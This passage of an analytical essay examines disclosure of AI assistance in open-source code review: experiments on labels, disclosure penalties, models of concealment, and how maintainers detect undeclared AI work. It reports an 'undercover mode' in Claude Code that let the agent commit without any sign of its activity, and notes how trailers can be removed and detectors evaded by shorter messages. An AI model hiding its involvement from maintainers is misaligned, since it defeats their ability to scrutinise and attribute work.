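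Older experiments had already found that labels affect attention. Tang and colleagues describe one in which Bertram and colleagues showed participants patches that all came from automatic repair tools, but labelled some of them as human-written. The participants scanned those patches differently from the rest.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, in which 385 developers reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed code revision. They varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the label credited a human or an AI, and controlled for whether the revision was correct. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether participants accepted good revisions or rejected bad ones, but participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

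This is the strongest evidence against the simple view that an AI label makes reviewers catch more faults. Reviewers may still have calibrated their scrutiny to the label, since a small effect could have gone undetected and the reported outcomes are final decisions. A participant might have studied an AI-labelled revision for longer and still made the same choice. The task was also narrow. Reviewers deciding on one suggested edit have little reason to wonder who will maintain it, whereas survey respondents often worried about that with whole pull requests.

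The result for complexity fits the model well. Complex code lowers k because an hour of reading catches fewer faults. Reviewers who don't spend more time on it will miss more faults, and a warning about complexity might help them more than one about AI.

The experiments suggest that a label can change how people look at code, at least when they expect to find faults. The evidence that it improves their decisions is much weaker. Jarmak proposes a more useful test, in which reviewers with their normal tools and workload would examine equivalent changes with and without disclosure. Researchers could plant defects in the changes and compare how many the reviewers found and how long they took.

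### What happens in real projects

Records of reviewers' actual behaviour don't suggest that AI work always gets closer attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same GitHub repositories. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents did much of the reviewing for the rest. When humans took part, they often steered an agent rather than independently assessing its work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review, possibly because the tasks were easy.

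The gap is smaller in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which counted formal reviews by a human other than the author. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use had such a review. The rate for those with traces was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. It may therefore reflect who submits AI-assisted work more than how reviewers respond to it.

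The same data show that reviewers commented less over time on pull requests both with and without traces of AI. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests, and 46% as many on those without traces of AI, as they had left on pull requests in early 2024, before any showed such traces. If reviewers were moving effort from unassisted to assisted changes, comments on assisted ones should have fallen less.

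Reviewers seem to put somewhat more work into AI-generated code once a discussion has started. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong et al., 2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This is compatible with a lower rate of review overall, since reviewers may skip many AI-generated changes and discuss others at length. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny, but they could also reflect worse code or contributors who can't answer reviewers' questions.

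None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a declaration. AI-assisted changes differ from others in size, purpose and authorship, and some come from maintainers who have already checked the agent's work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues that comes closer. It found more disclosure and richer review discussions in projects that had adopted explicit AI policies, but those projects may pay more attention to review regardless of the policy.

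*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a label designed to predict faults. At Meta, a language model estimates the chance that each code change will cause a production incident. The trial covered more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. For changes in the treatment group, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without approval from a recommended reviewer.

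The treatment increased comments on the changes by about 6% and the time reviewers spent looking at them by about 1%. Authors abandoned 13% more of the changes, and 9.6% more ended up below the high-risk threshold. Paraspatki and colleagues didn't measure whether fewer incidents followed, and a better risk score partly reflects authors meeting the scoring model's criteria. Still, the trial shows that an organisation can direct more attention to a small set of risky changes while adding very little reviewing time.

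An AI declaration is a much cruder signal than Meta's risk score, and it doesn't add an extra reviewer. If a project already had a good score based on the change itself, reviewers would learn less from knowing that AI had helped. Most volunteer projects have no such score, so a declaration may be one of the few clues they can get easily.

### The case for ignoring the tool

Some projects don't require a declaration. Hora and Robbes quote the policy of the database ClickHouse, which describes AI as "a normal developer's tool, similar to an IDE, an OS, or a keyboard" (an IDE is a program for writing code). Contributors may describe how they used AI if they like. The maintainers of Cypress, a tool for testing websites, neither restrict AI use nor require disclosure. The maintainers of Goose, an AI agent, tell contributors they don't need to mention using AI because "it would be odd if you had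 not".

Goose's reason is the saturation result. If practically everyone who contributes to an AI agent uses one, a declaration doesn't distinguish one contributor from another. ClickHouse argues that programmers have never had to declare their editor, and that a fault does the same damage whoever or whatever wrote it. That argument would apply even if only half of the contributors used AI.

Others hold as a principle that maintainers should judge code on its quality alone. There are good reasons for this. A careless person can write bad code by hand, and a reviewer who relaxes because a change carries no declaration will miss it. In the model's example, the time lost to that mistake is 0.34 hours per change. Reviewers may also hold a declaration against the person who made it, whatever the quality of the code. Rahman and colleagues, whose respondents mostly favour stricter evidence, warn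 that demanding extra checks regardless of the evidence already supplied could waste effort and disadvantage well-tested work.

The principle seems right for the final decision, since a change's origin shouldn't count against it once a reviewer has established that it is correct, well designed and easy to maintain. But the reviewer doesn't know any of that when deciding how long to spend on the change, and maintainers already base their first guess about its quality on clues outside the code. In the survey, 77.9% of respondents said an author's track record influenced their initial trust in a human-written pull request.

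Unlike a keyboard, an AI tool can produce 200 plausible lines that its user has never read, and this difference matters to reviewers. People who wrote a change by hand usually had some idea of what it was meant to do, even if they were wrong, and could discuss it with the reviewer. With generated code, one respondent complained, "there's no author intent to appeal to". Respondents also gave less weight to a contributor's knowledge of the subsystem when the contributor had prompted an AI than when they had written the code themselves.

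The best argument for a declaration is that it prompts the reviewer to find out whether anyone understands the change. Understanding matters even if the code works today, because someone will have to repair or extend it later. In the model, that burden belongs in L. The maintainers of OpenClaw, another AI agent, call AI pull requests "first-class citizens" and still ask for disclosure "so reviewers know what to look for". They evidently expect the information to be useful even where AI use is common, while the maintainers of Goose, a similar project, concluded the opposite.

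A declaration of AI assistance doesn't show whether anyone understands the change, since a contributor can truthfully write "AI-assisted" without having read any of the generated code. Rahman and colleagues asked which materials would make review more efficient, and the answers suggest that reviewers want something more specific. For AI-authored changes, 35.6% chose a summary of which parts were generated and which were edited by hand, and 33.9% chose an explicit statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change". Both shares were far higher than for human-written work. Interest in naming a maintenance owner hardly differed, at 12.6% against 13.8%, so reviewers seem to value a name alone less than a person's commitment to explain and maintain the code.

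In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the same researchers report that AI authorship was not in itself a reason to reject a change. Respondents were more willing to review an AI-authored change if its scope was limited, its rationale was grounded in the project and its contributor replied to questions. They also wanted validation beyond the project's automatic tests.

More specific declarations could also avoid much of the saturation problem. Suppose again that 95% of changes are assisted, with an average fault probability of 0.4, but that a person has carefully checked half of these. Suppose the fault probability is 0.2 for the checked changes and 0.6 for the unchecked ones. A declaration of AI use alone still saves only 0.03 hours per change, while one that also says whether the change was checked saves about 0.17 hours, three-quarters of the gain in the original half-and-half case. These numbers,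 like the earlier ones, are illustrative, and they assume that contributors answer truthfully. Someone who hasn't read the code can easily claim to have checked it, so the reviewer may still have to ask a question that only a person who understands the change could answer.

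## What disclosure costs the contributor

Contributors who disclose AI use may find that reviewers trust them less, think them less competent or reject more of their work, even if they could have submitted identical code without disclosing it. Several experiments have measured this disclosure penalty, and the results depend heavily on who is judging. The penalty also matters to maintainers, because a large one encourages contributors to hide their AI use, and those who hide it may be the ones whose work most needs checking.

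### Experiments that found a penalty

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 preregistered experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total. In every experiment, participants trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025) gives three of the results. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less if the designers disclosed it.

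Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so contributors probably can't avoid suspicion by pointing out that the project's rules required them to disclose. Trust fell less, but still fell, among participants with favourable attitudes to technology.

Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, proposed that disclosure makes a person's way of working seem unusual, which makes the person seem less committed to the job and then less authentic. Their experiment supported that sequence. Authenticity seems especially important in writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, a series of 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, found that people rated creative writing lower if they believed AI had helped with it, and several attempts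 to reduce the effect failed. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 readers also thought less of an author who had used AI, most of all for emotional and personal writing. Few maintainers need a bug fix to express personal feeling, but they do care about commitment, since someone has to look after the code later.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments on perceived laziness and competence, with 4,439 participants in total. Dolan (2025) describes all four in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less willing to disclose the tool.

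Their fears had some basis. Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, from a colleague or from no one. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups, whatever the employee's age, sex or occupation. When 1,718 people then acted as hiring managers, those who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to choose candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, the penalty for using AI disappeared for digital tasks that clearly suited it.

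All of these judges were assessing a stranger they had only read about. A maintainer often knows as little about a new contributor, but can read and run the code.

*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to code review, in which 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company evaluated identical Python code that another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. They rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average if they believed AI had helped. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the mean fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale. This is a fairly small difference, about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.31).

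The engineers did not rate the work itself significantly lower. They could accept the code and still think less of its author, so a maintainer might merge a change but, because of the declaration, trust the contributor's next change less.

The penalty also varied by group. Women lost 0.83 points for using AI and men lost 0.41. Reviewers who had not adopted the company's AI assistant took off 0.90 points, while those who had adopted it did not change their ratings significantly. Men who did not use the assistant were the harshest, rating women 1.79 points lower for using AI. Only 41% of the company's engineers had tried the assistant after a year, so non-users strongly influenced the overall result.

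The same researchers asked 919 engineers whether their manager would think less of their coding ability after learning that they used AI. The engineers expected little loss on average, with mean ratings below 2 on a 7-point scale. But only 33% of those who expected a severe penalty used the assistant, compared with 61% of those who expected almost none. An engineer who avoids a tool for fear of what a manager will think would presumably also hesitate to disclose using it.

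Reviewers' suspicion of machines predates language models. In 2020 Huang and colleagues scanned software engineers' brains during code review and found that the engineers rejected patches labelled as machine-made more often than patches labelled as human-made. The engineers acknowledged a bias against machines roughly three times as large as their gender bias. These findings may not fully apply to disclosed AI assistance, because the labels credited an autonomous program, while a contributor who declares AI help is still the author.

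### The Microsoft experiment

*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general penalty. In October and November 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, producing 1,788 reviews. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the supposed author was a Level 1 Engineer (junior) or a Principal Engineer (senior), and whether the commit message ended by stating that AI had assisted with the code or that no AI had been used.

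The AI sentence had no detectable effect on ratings of the author's competence (d = −0.07) or on any other outcome, including perceived code quality and the author's perceived laziness. The 95% confidence interval for competence ran from a penalty of 0.13 standard deviations to a gain of 0.06. Butler and colleagues calculated that the Chinese result would be a penalty of about 0.28 on the same scale, well outside that range.

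Job titles did affect the ratings. The engineers rated junior authors 0.18 standard deviations less competent, and they rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when a junior author was credited with it. They left about the same number of comments either way. Using AI did not lower junior authors' ratings measurably more than it lowered other authors'. An unknown contributor to an open-source project may lose more by being unknown than by disclosing AI use, though the experiment compared job grades within a company, not newcomers with regular contributors.

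Butler and colleagues found no AI penalty among their participants, and they think the penalty fades where AI use is normal. Of these participants, 97.8% used AI to generate code and 81.2% used it for reviews, and most were very comfortable with managers and colleagues knowing. In the Chinese data, the penalty was likewise almost zero among reviewers who used AI (d = −0.02), but it was substantial among those who didn't (d = −0.46).

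The Microsoft study has limits. It covered only one company, which sells AI coding tools. The declaration was a plain sentence in a commit message, with no badge or highlighting, and the researchers did not check whether participants had noticed it. Some clearly had, since 28 of 238 reviews with written feedback mentioned AI when the declaration said AI had helped, compared with 7 of 236 when it said AI had not.

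If people who missed the sentence could not react to it, the average effect understates the effect on those who saw it. If half of the participants noticed it, the confidence interval would still allow a penalty of up to 0.26 among them, nearly as large as the Chinese result. The study rules out a penalty of 0.28 among people who saw the sentence only if at least 46% of participants did. That seems likely for a short sentence directly above the code, but nobody measured how many noticed it.

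The comparison was also slightly artificial because authors who had not used AI said so, whereas in most open-source projects, contributors who don't declare AI use say nothing about it.

The penalty for disclosure may persist even where AI use is widespread. In Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 94% of US knowledge workers reported using AI at work. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 of them, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a hypothetical colleague for a prominent project if that colleague had disclosed AI use, even though the output was identical. Atlassian sells workplace software and its participants were not specifically programmers, so the result doesn't directly contradict the Microsoft one. But it suggests that people who use AI themselves can still hold it against others.

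The penalty is probably small when a reviewer programs with AI and can examine the code. It could be considerable when the reviewer avoids AI or knows nothing about the contributor except the declaration. Open-source maintainers include both kinds of reviewer, and a newcomer often can't tell which kind will read the pull request.

### Credit and reception on GitHub

Public project records give only a rough idea of how often programmers credit AI. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, analysed 14,300 GitHub commits from 2023 to 2025 and found explicit credit, such as "generated by Claude", in 29.5% of them. That figure is not a disclosure rate, because Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, which leaves out everyone who used AI and said nothing. Another 64.8% only mentioned a tool, and some of these, such as "add Copilot support", may have been written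 without AI.

Explicit credit appeared in 80.5% of the commits that mentioned Claude and 9.0% of those that mentioned Copilot. Kraishan attributes this to different cultures around the tools, including the emphasis on transparency at Anthropic, Claude's developer. Default settings seem a more likely explanation. Claude Code, like some other agents, adds a co-author line by default, so its users have to act to hide its involvement, whereas programmers who accept an autocomplete suggestion have to disclose it themselves.

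Kraishan also compared 2,897 pull requests that only mentioned an AI tool with 311 that explicitly credited AI. Those that credited AI received 21% more comments on average (3.68 against 3.05), and the share of comments containing questions was 23% higher. The tone of the comments was close to neutral in both groups, but slightly more negative where AI was credited. By the usual statistical standards, all of these differences are small or negligible.

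There was no sign of a backlash, which is mildly reassuring for contributors. But a pull request written by an AI and one that adds support for an AI product are different kinds of work and would attract different comments anyway. Most of the commits also came from little-known repositories, and fewer than a quarter could be matched to a pull request, so many contributors may have had no reviewer to worry about.

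Disclosure is much rarer when the sample doesn't depend on the names of AI tools. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined 11 quantum-computing projects and eight other scientific projects written in Python. In the median quantum project, 0.43% of pull requests from 2026 disclosed AI use. The median for the other eight was 4.56%, although all eight ask for disclosure in the form that contributors fill in. A few enthusiasts can distort such figures. In one project, 1,145 commits disclosed AI use, half of the year's total, and one maintainer wrote 1,107 of them.

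No field study shows how much declaring AI use lowers a pull request's chance of being merged. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) cites earlier work in which projects merged a significantly smaller share of pull requests from AI agents than from humans. It adds that pull requests with more review activity were more likely to be merged if they came from humans, but less likely if they came from agents. Reviewers may have been harder on the agents, or the agents' code may have been worse. The experiment with 385 developers described earlier held the code constant, and an AI label did not measurably change whether reviewers accepted a revision.

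Declaring AI use may burden contributors more through requests for explanation than through rejections. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automatic tests. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents gave a lower rating when AI had generated the change and 21 gave a higher one. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. Experienced reviewers were about as demanding as inexperienced ones. The question about AI always came second and was worded a little differently, so the researchers treat these gaps as upper bounds.

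### The choice to declare

A simple model shows when a contributor gains from declaring. Let V be the value of a merge to the contributor and Δ the amount by which a declaration lowers the chance of getting one. R is any other cost of declaring, such as lost standing or time spent on explanations. If the contributor conceals the AI use, maintainers discover it with probability q, and the contributor then suffers a loss S. Finally, H is the value the contributor places on being honest. Declaring is the better choice if

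ΔV + R < qS + H

The left side is the expected loss from declaring. The right side is the expected sanction for concealment plus the value of honesty.

Suppose declaring AI assistance cuts the chance of a merge by 10 percentage points, a sanction is as bad for the contributor as losing one merge, and R and H are both zero. The contributor then conceals the assistance unless maintainers catch at least 10% of concealed cases. The table changes one assumption at a time.

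| Assumption | Share of concealment that maintainers must catch |
|---|---|
| Base case | 10% |
| The contributor values honesty at 5% of a merge | 5% |
| Declaring also costs standing worth 5% of a merge | 15% |
| Discovery costs the contributor as much as five merges | 2% |
| Discovery costs only a twentieth of a merge | No rate is high enough |
| The project rejects all declared AI work, and silence gives a 60% chance of a merge | 60% |

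Regular contributors who hide their use of AI risk losing years of accumulated trust if they are discovered. Someone who wants a single merged change for a CV and never plans to return has almost nothing to lose, and even a permanent ban from the project may not deter them. As the last row shows, contributors who admit using AI in a project that prohibits it lose any chance of a merge, so a ban on AI needs far better detection than a disclosure rule does.

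S includes more than the formal sanction. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else exposed a person's AI use than when the person admitted it. Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 1,500 people who read public health messages. Disclosing AI use at the start made the message less credible but preserved the institution's credibility, whereas a later revelation substantially damaged trust in the source. But readers did not suspect AI use when nobody disclosed it, and a large loss deters few people if they think discovery is unlikely.

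Contributors also decide whether to disclose based on the penalty they expect, which may differ from the real one. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) surveyed open-source developers, and 68% said they would share their AI chat history. Some of the others feared stigma or looking incompetent, and some had practical objections, such as making more work for reviewers. The developers worried more about other people's AI-generated code than about their own. This could make even honest contributors less likely to disclose, since those who are confident in their own work may feel that a warning meant for careless users doesn't apply to them.

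In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent would admit to AI use because otherwise "I'd be taking way more credit than I deserve". Others were willing to disclose if they could explain how limited the help had been, but feared that a bare label would make people think they had done no work. Such people risk less by disclosing under a rule that asks for the extent of AI use, as Spec Kit's does, than by adding a trailer that reads only `Assisted-by: LLM`.

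Yang and colleagues observed that many projects try to reduce the penalty contributors expect for disclosing AI assistance by promising not to police tools. That promise is hard to keep in full, because disclosure invites closer scrutiny, which is itself a penalty for anyone whose code might not pass it.

### Who declares

Careless contributors have more to lose from closer scrutiny than careful ones, so they may be less likely to disclose their use of AI. If mainly careful people disclose, reviewers who rely on the label to decide what to scrutinise will check careful work more closely than careless work.

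The earlier model of review effort shows how this could happen. With its illustrative numbers, a reviewer catches 50% of the faults in undeclared changes and 87.5% of those in declared ones. Suppose reviewers reject a change when they find a fault, and there is no other penalty. Declaring then lowers the chance of a merge by 7.5 percentage points for a careful contributor whose AI-assisted changes are faulty 20% of the time, and by 22.5 points for a careless one whose changes are faulty 60% of the time.

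If the sanction again equals the value of one merge, a careful contributor declares AI use when maintainers catch more than 7.5% of concealed AI use, and a careless one only when maintainers catch more than 22.5%. At a detection rate between the two, such as 15%, only careful contributors declare, even if neither group cares about honesty.

Now suppose that half of all changes are unassisted, with a fault rate of 10%, and that careful and careless AI users each submit a quarter. The declared changes have a fault rate of 20%. The undeclared changes, which mix unassisted work with careless AI work, have a fault rate of about 27%, so a declaration is now a sign of lower risk.

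A reviewer who still relies on the original figures, 40% for declared work and 10% for the rest, spends 0.56 hours more per change than one who ignores the labels and treats every change alike. This includes the time later lost to missed faults. The share of changes accepted with an undetected fault rises from 5% to nearly 11%. Among the careless AI changes, it reaches 30%, compared with 12% when the reviewer ignores the labels.

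Careless AI work is often easier to recognise, for instance when its author can't answer a simple question about it. Careless concealers may therefore be more likely to be caught, which works against selection. In this example, maintainers would have to catch them three times as often as careful concealers to cancel out the difference in merge chances. But careless contributors may also have less standing to lose, so the risk of being caught may deter them less.

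*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9% of the pull requests that maintainers had called AI slop, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. The remaining 84.5% had no disclosure at any point. A reviewer who relied on labels to decide how closely to read would have read most of these pull requests less carefully.

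The figure doesn't prove that careful contributors disclose AI use more often. That would require the disclosure rate for good AI-assisted work, which is hard to establish because nobody can count the cases where contributors didn't mention AI. Some of the projects also may not have asked for disclosure.

Reviewers could respond to selection by reading undeclared work more closely than declared work. With the fault rates above, the best split would be 1.39 hours on each declared change and 1.67 hours on each undeclared one, which would save less than half a minute per change compared with having no labels. The saving wouldn't last, because careless contributors would then get a lighter review by declaring, and once they all did, declared work would again be riskier than undeclared work.

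## How declarations are checked and enforced

Disclosure rules rely on contributors to report their own use of AI. Maintainers see the finished change but not how the contributor made it, so a missing declaration could mean that the contributor used no AI or that they used it without saying so. To find out which, maintainers can look for marks left by coding tools, question the contributor, judge the style or run an automated detector. Only the marks come close to proof, and contributors can remove them.

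### Marks left by coding tools

By default, Claude Code adds a co-author line naming the model that made the commit, such as `Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5`, according to a guide by the developer site VelvetShark. GitHub Copilot's agent and Google's Jules commit from their own accounts. These marks appear even if the contributor has never read the project's disclosure rule.

Trailers that credit an AI tool are easy to remove. VelvetShark's method for removing Claude Code's trailer is one line in a settings file. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can also replace the trailer with any text, and that the code editor Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases of its editor, Visual Studio Code. A rise or fall in the number of trailers may therefore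 reflect a new default rather than a change in how often people use AI or disclose it.

A trailer can be missing for honest reasons. Some people remove it because of rules at work, Requests and RustPython forbid co-author lines, and at least one kernel maintainer stripped trailers that contributors had included. A search of the commit history alone would also miss most of the agents visible in pull requests. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that commits and pull requests revealed almost entirely different populations of agents.

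Anthropic's own employees apparently had a more thorough way to avoid leaving signs of AI use. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the company had accidentally included an internal debugging file in a Claude Code update, exposing its source code. Anthropic blamed a packaging error. DeepLearning.AI, an AI education company, reported in *Inside Claude Code* that the code contained an "undercover mode", which let the agent commit to public repositories without a signature or any other sign of its activity. According to the developer blog AkitaOnRails (2026), the mode was for Anthropic employees working on public and open-source projects and was meant to stop the agent from accidentally revealing internal information.

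Anthropic explained the leak but not the mode. Keeping an unreleased model secret is an understandable reason to omit its name, but a trailer with only `Assisted-by: LLM` would also have kept it secret.

### Questions about the change

A maintainer who suspects that nobody understands a change can ask, for example, why it handles an error in a certain way or whether the new test fails on the old code. Many policies prepare contributors for such questions. The maintainers of PostHog, a product-analytics tool, tell contributors to understand their code, test it "and be ready to explain".

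Contributors can paste a maintainer's question into a chatbot and send back its answer. That may be one reason why 78 of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues surveyed forbid AI in comments, discussions and reviews, while only 42 forbid it in code. The maintainers of the DuckDB database may hide comments they believe an AI wrote. But a ban on AI-written replies is as hard to check as the original declaration. A live conversation would be harder to fake, though few volunteers have time to hold one with every newcomer.

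Questions also test whether contributors understand their code, which they can do after using AI carefully or fail to do after writing everything by hand. Questions are therefore a poor way to enforce disclosure. They still protect the project well, because maintainers mostly want to know whether anyone understands the code, though the maintainers of Gemini Voyager tell contributors that they don't need to fully understand every generated line.

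The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, use a check that takes almost none of their time. They apply the label "maybe automated" to submissions that seem to come entirely from an AI, and the project closes these after three days unless a real person responds. A response shows only that someone is there.

### Suspicion based on style

Maintainers also learn to recognise typical AI output. Apache Flink, a data-processing system, has maintainers who list some signs: long unreviewed prose, scaffolding that does nothing, tests that don't exercise the change, and padded commit messages. Useless tests and empty scaffolding are good reasons to close a pull request whoever wrote it. Long-windedness is weaker evidence of AI use, because some people write that way.

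Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute at open-tv, a media player, where the maintainer closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and its commits carried no agent signature. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but they were judging the same public evidence, which doesn't settle who was right. The maintainer could have refused the pull request as too large to review, without having to judge whether AI wrote it.

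Style is also becoming a less reliable sign of AI use. In the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, commits with no sign of AI grew between 2020 and 2026, both in the length of their messages and in the number of lines changed per file. Programmers may have picked up habits from AI tools, or some of these commits may contain undeclared AI work.

### Automated detectors

Detectors estimate from the text of a change whether an AI wrote it. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven detectors designed for ordinary prose and found that they performed poorly on code. In a comparison in *Droid* (2025), detectors built for code wrongly flagged between 2% and 62% of human-written samples.

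In the most realistic test, Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, used signatures to identify the commits made by five coding agents, then removed the signatures. They trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others, where agents had made 5.9% of the commits.

The best detector achieved an AUC of 0.859, meaning it would rate a random agent commit as more likely to be AI work than a random human commit about 86% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The detector did much worse at deciding which commits to flag. It caught 49.7% of the agent commits, and only 33.2% of its flags were correct. In every 1,000 commits, it would flag about 29 of the 59 made by agents and another 59 of the 941 labelled as human.

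Most of the signal for detecting Claude Code came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In the typical repository, the median message was 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for humans. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository, the AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600, and with the code alone it was 0.533, barely better than chance. Anyone who wants to hide their use of Claude Code could therefore make it much harder to detect by writing shorter messages.

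Detectors also struggle with tools missing from their training data. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, the same type of detector had an AUC of 0.524 on its commits and caught 2.4% of them. A simpler detector that relied mostly on message length and change size had a higher AUC, 0.702, but caught only 0.5% of the commits at the threshold chosen on known agents. Detection can also get worse for familiar tools. The AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months as fewer of its commits used a recognisable template.

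The detectors may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. Commits counted as human if they had no recognised signature, so the test relied on the same declarations that a detector is supposed to check, and some apparent false alarms may have been correct. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of another dataset in which 5% of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human contained explicit agent identifiers.

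*From Tokens to Files* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring false alarms on code that people wrote before AI assistance was widespread. Its detector wrongly flagged 17.33% of lines and 9% to 10% of blocks, but flagged whole files only about a tenth as often. At the line-level rate, it would flag about 35 lines in a handwritten 200-line fix. Flagging whole files is safer, but if 1% of handwritten files are wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, a handwritten pull request with 20 files still has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Older code may also be easier to classify than recent code. One of Horikawa and colleagues' detectors separated agent commits from human ones more easily when the human commits dated from 2023 and 2024 than when they were recent.

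### False accusations

Even an accurate detector can produce many false positives if few undeclared changes used AI. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 undeclared changes used AI, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 10% of the other 900. It would flag 90 changes correctly and 90 incorrectly.

In general, if a share π of undeclared changes used AI, and a detector catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the probability that an accusation is correct is:

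P(AI use | flag) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The table shows the results of this formula for the example, two variations on it, and the best detector in the test by Horikawa and colleagues.

| Case | Changes that used AI (π) | AI changes caught (s) | False alarms (f) | Correct accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| More undeclared AI use | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Fewer false alarms | 10% | 90% | 1% | 91% |
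| Horikawa and colleagues | 5.9% | 49.7% | 6.3% | 33% |

With AI use at 10%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5% before only one accusation in 20 was wrong.

Accusations become less reliable as more people declare their AI use. If half of the 100 people who concealed it in the example began to declare it, the detector would produce 45 correct accusations. It would still produce 90 false ones, because the number of handwritten changes would be the same, so two-thirds of the accusations would be wrong. Detectors are most reliable where concealment is common, but a maintainer could often guess correctly in those cases without one.

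A detector that catches half of concealed AI use might still deter people from concealing it. In the base case of the earlier model of a contributor's choice, declaring AI use becomes worthwhile once maintainers catch 10% of concealed use. But maintainers who rejected every flagged change would reject two apparently handwritten changes for each one made by an agent, based on the figures from Horikawa and colleagues.

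Maintainers can more reasonably use a flag to decide whom to question. Suppose they question all 180 flagged contributors in the example, and that 60% of those who used AI and 10% of those who didn't are unable to explain their change. Of the 63 people who can't explain their change, 54, or 86%, used AI. The other 36 who concealed their AI use go undetected, but they understand what they submitted. These percentages are invented, and 180 conversations would be a lot of work for volunteers. Horikawa and colleagues likewise conclude that detectors can help prioritise commits for review but can't replace recorded attribution.

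### Sanctions

Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions in the policies they surveyed.

| Measure | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request | 91 | rqlite, a database, may close apparent AI slop without comment |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, bans people who repeatedly submit slop |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | Zed accepts no contributions from them |
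| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | mypy, a code checker for Python, closes newcomers' pull requests if an LLM wrote most of them |
| Require approval in advance | 6 | Docusaurus, a website builder, requires it for significant changes |
| Give instructions to agents | 4 | llama.cpp tells autonomous agents to remove it from their list of targets |
| Label the pull request | 4 | Vitest uses "maybe automated" |
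| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | Kilo Code, a coding agent, generally allows three at a time |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | PocketBase, a server program, temporarily accepts them only from existing collaborators |
| Denounce the user | 3 | Ghostty keeps a public list |

Most of these measures punish or prevent bad work, not concealment of AI use. Maintainers can close a pull request because its tests are useless, without proving that an AI wrote it.

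The policy of Deno, a system for running JavaScript, is an exception. Its maintainers promise "no penalty for using AI tools" but reject pull requests "if there is suspicion of undisclosed AI usage". Suspicion is a low standard, and contributors who wrote all their code themselves can't easily prove that they did. In the maintainers' defence, they don't have to merge anyone's code, and a mistaken rejection affects only one change. But if declaring AI use really carries no penalty, the rule gives people whose handwritten code looks machine-made a reason to falsely declare that they used AI.

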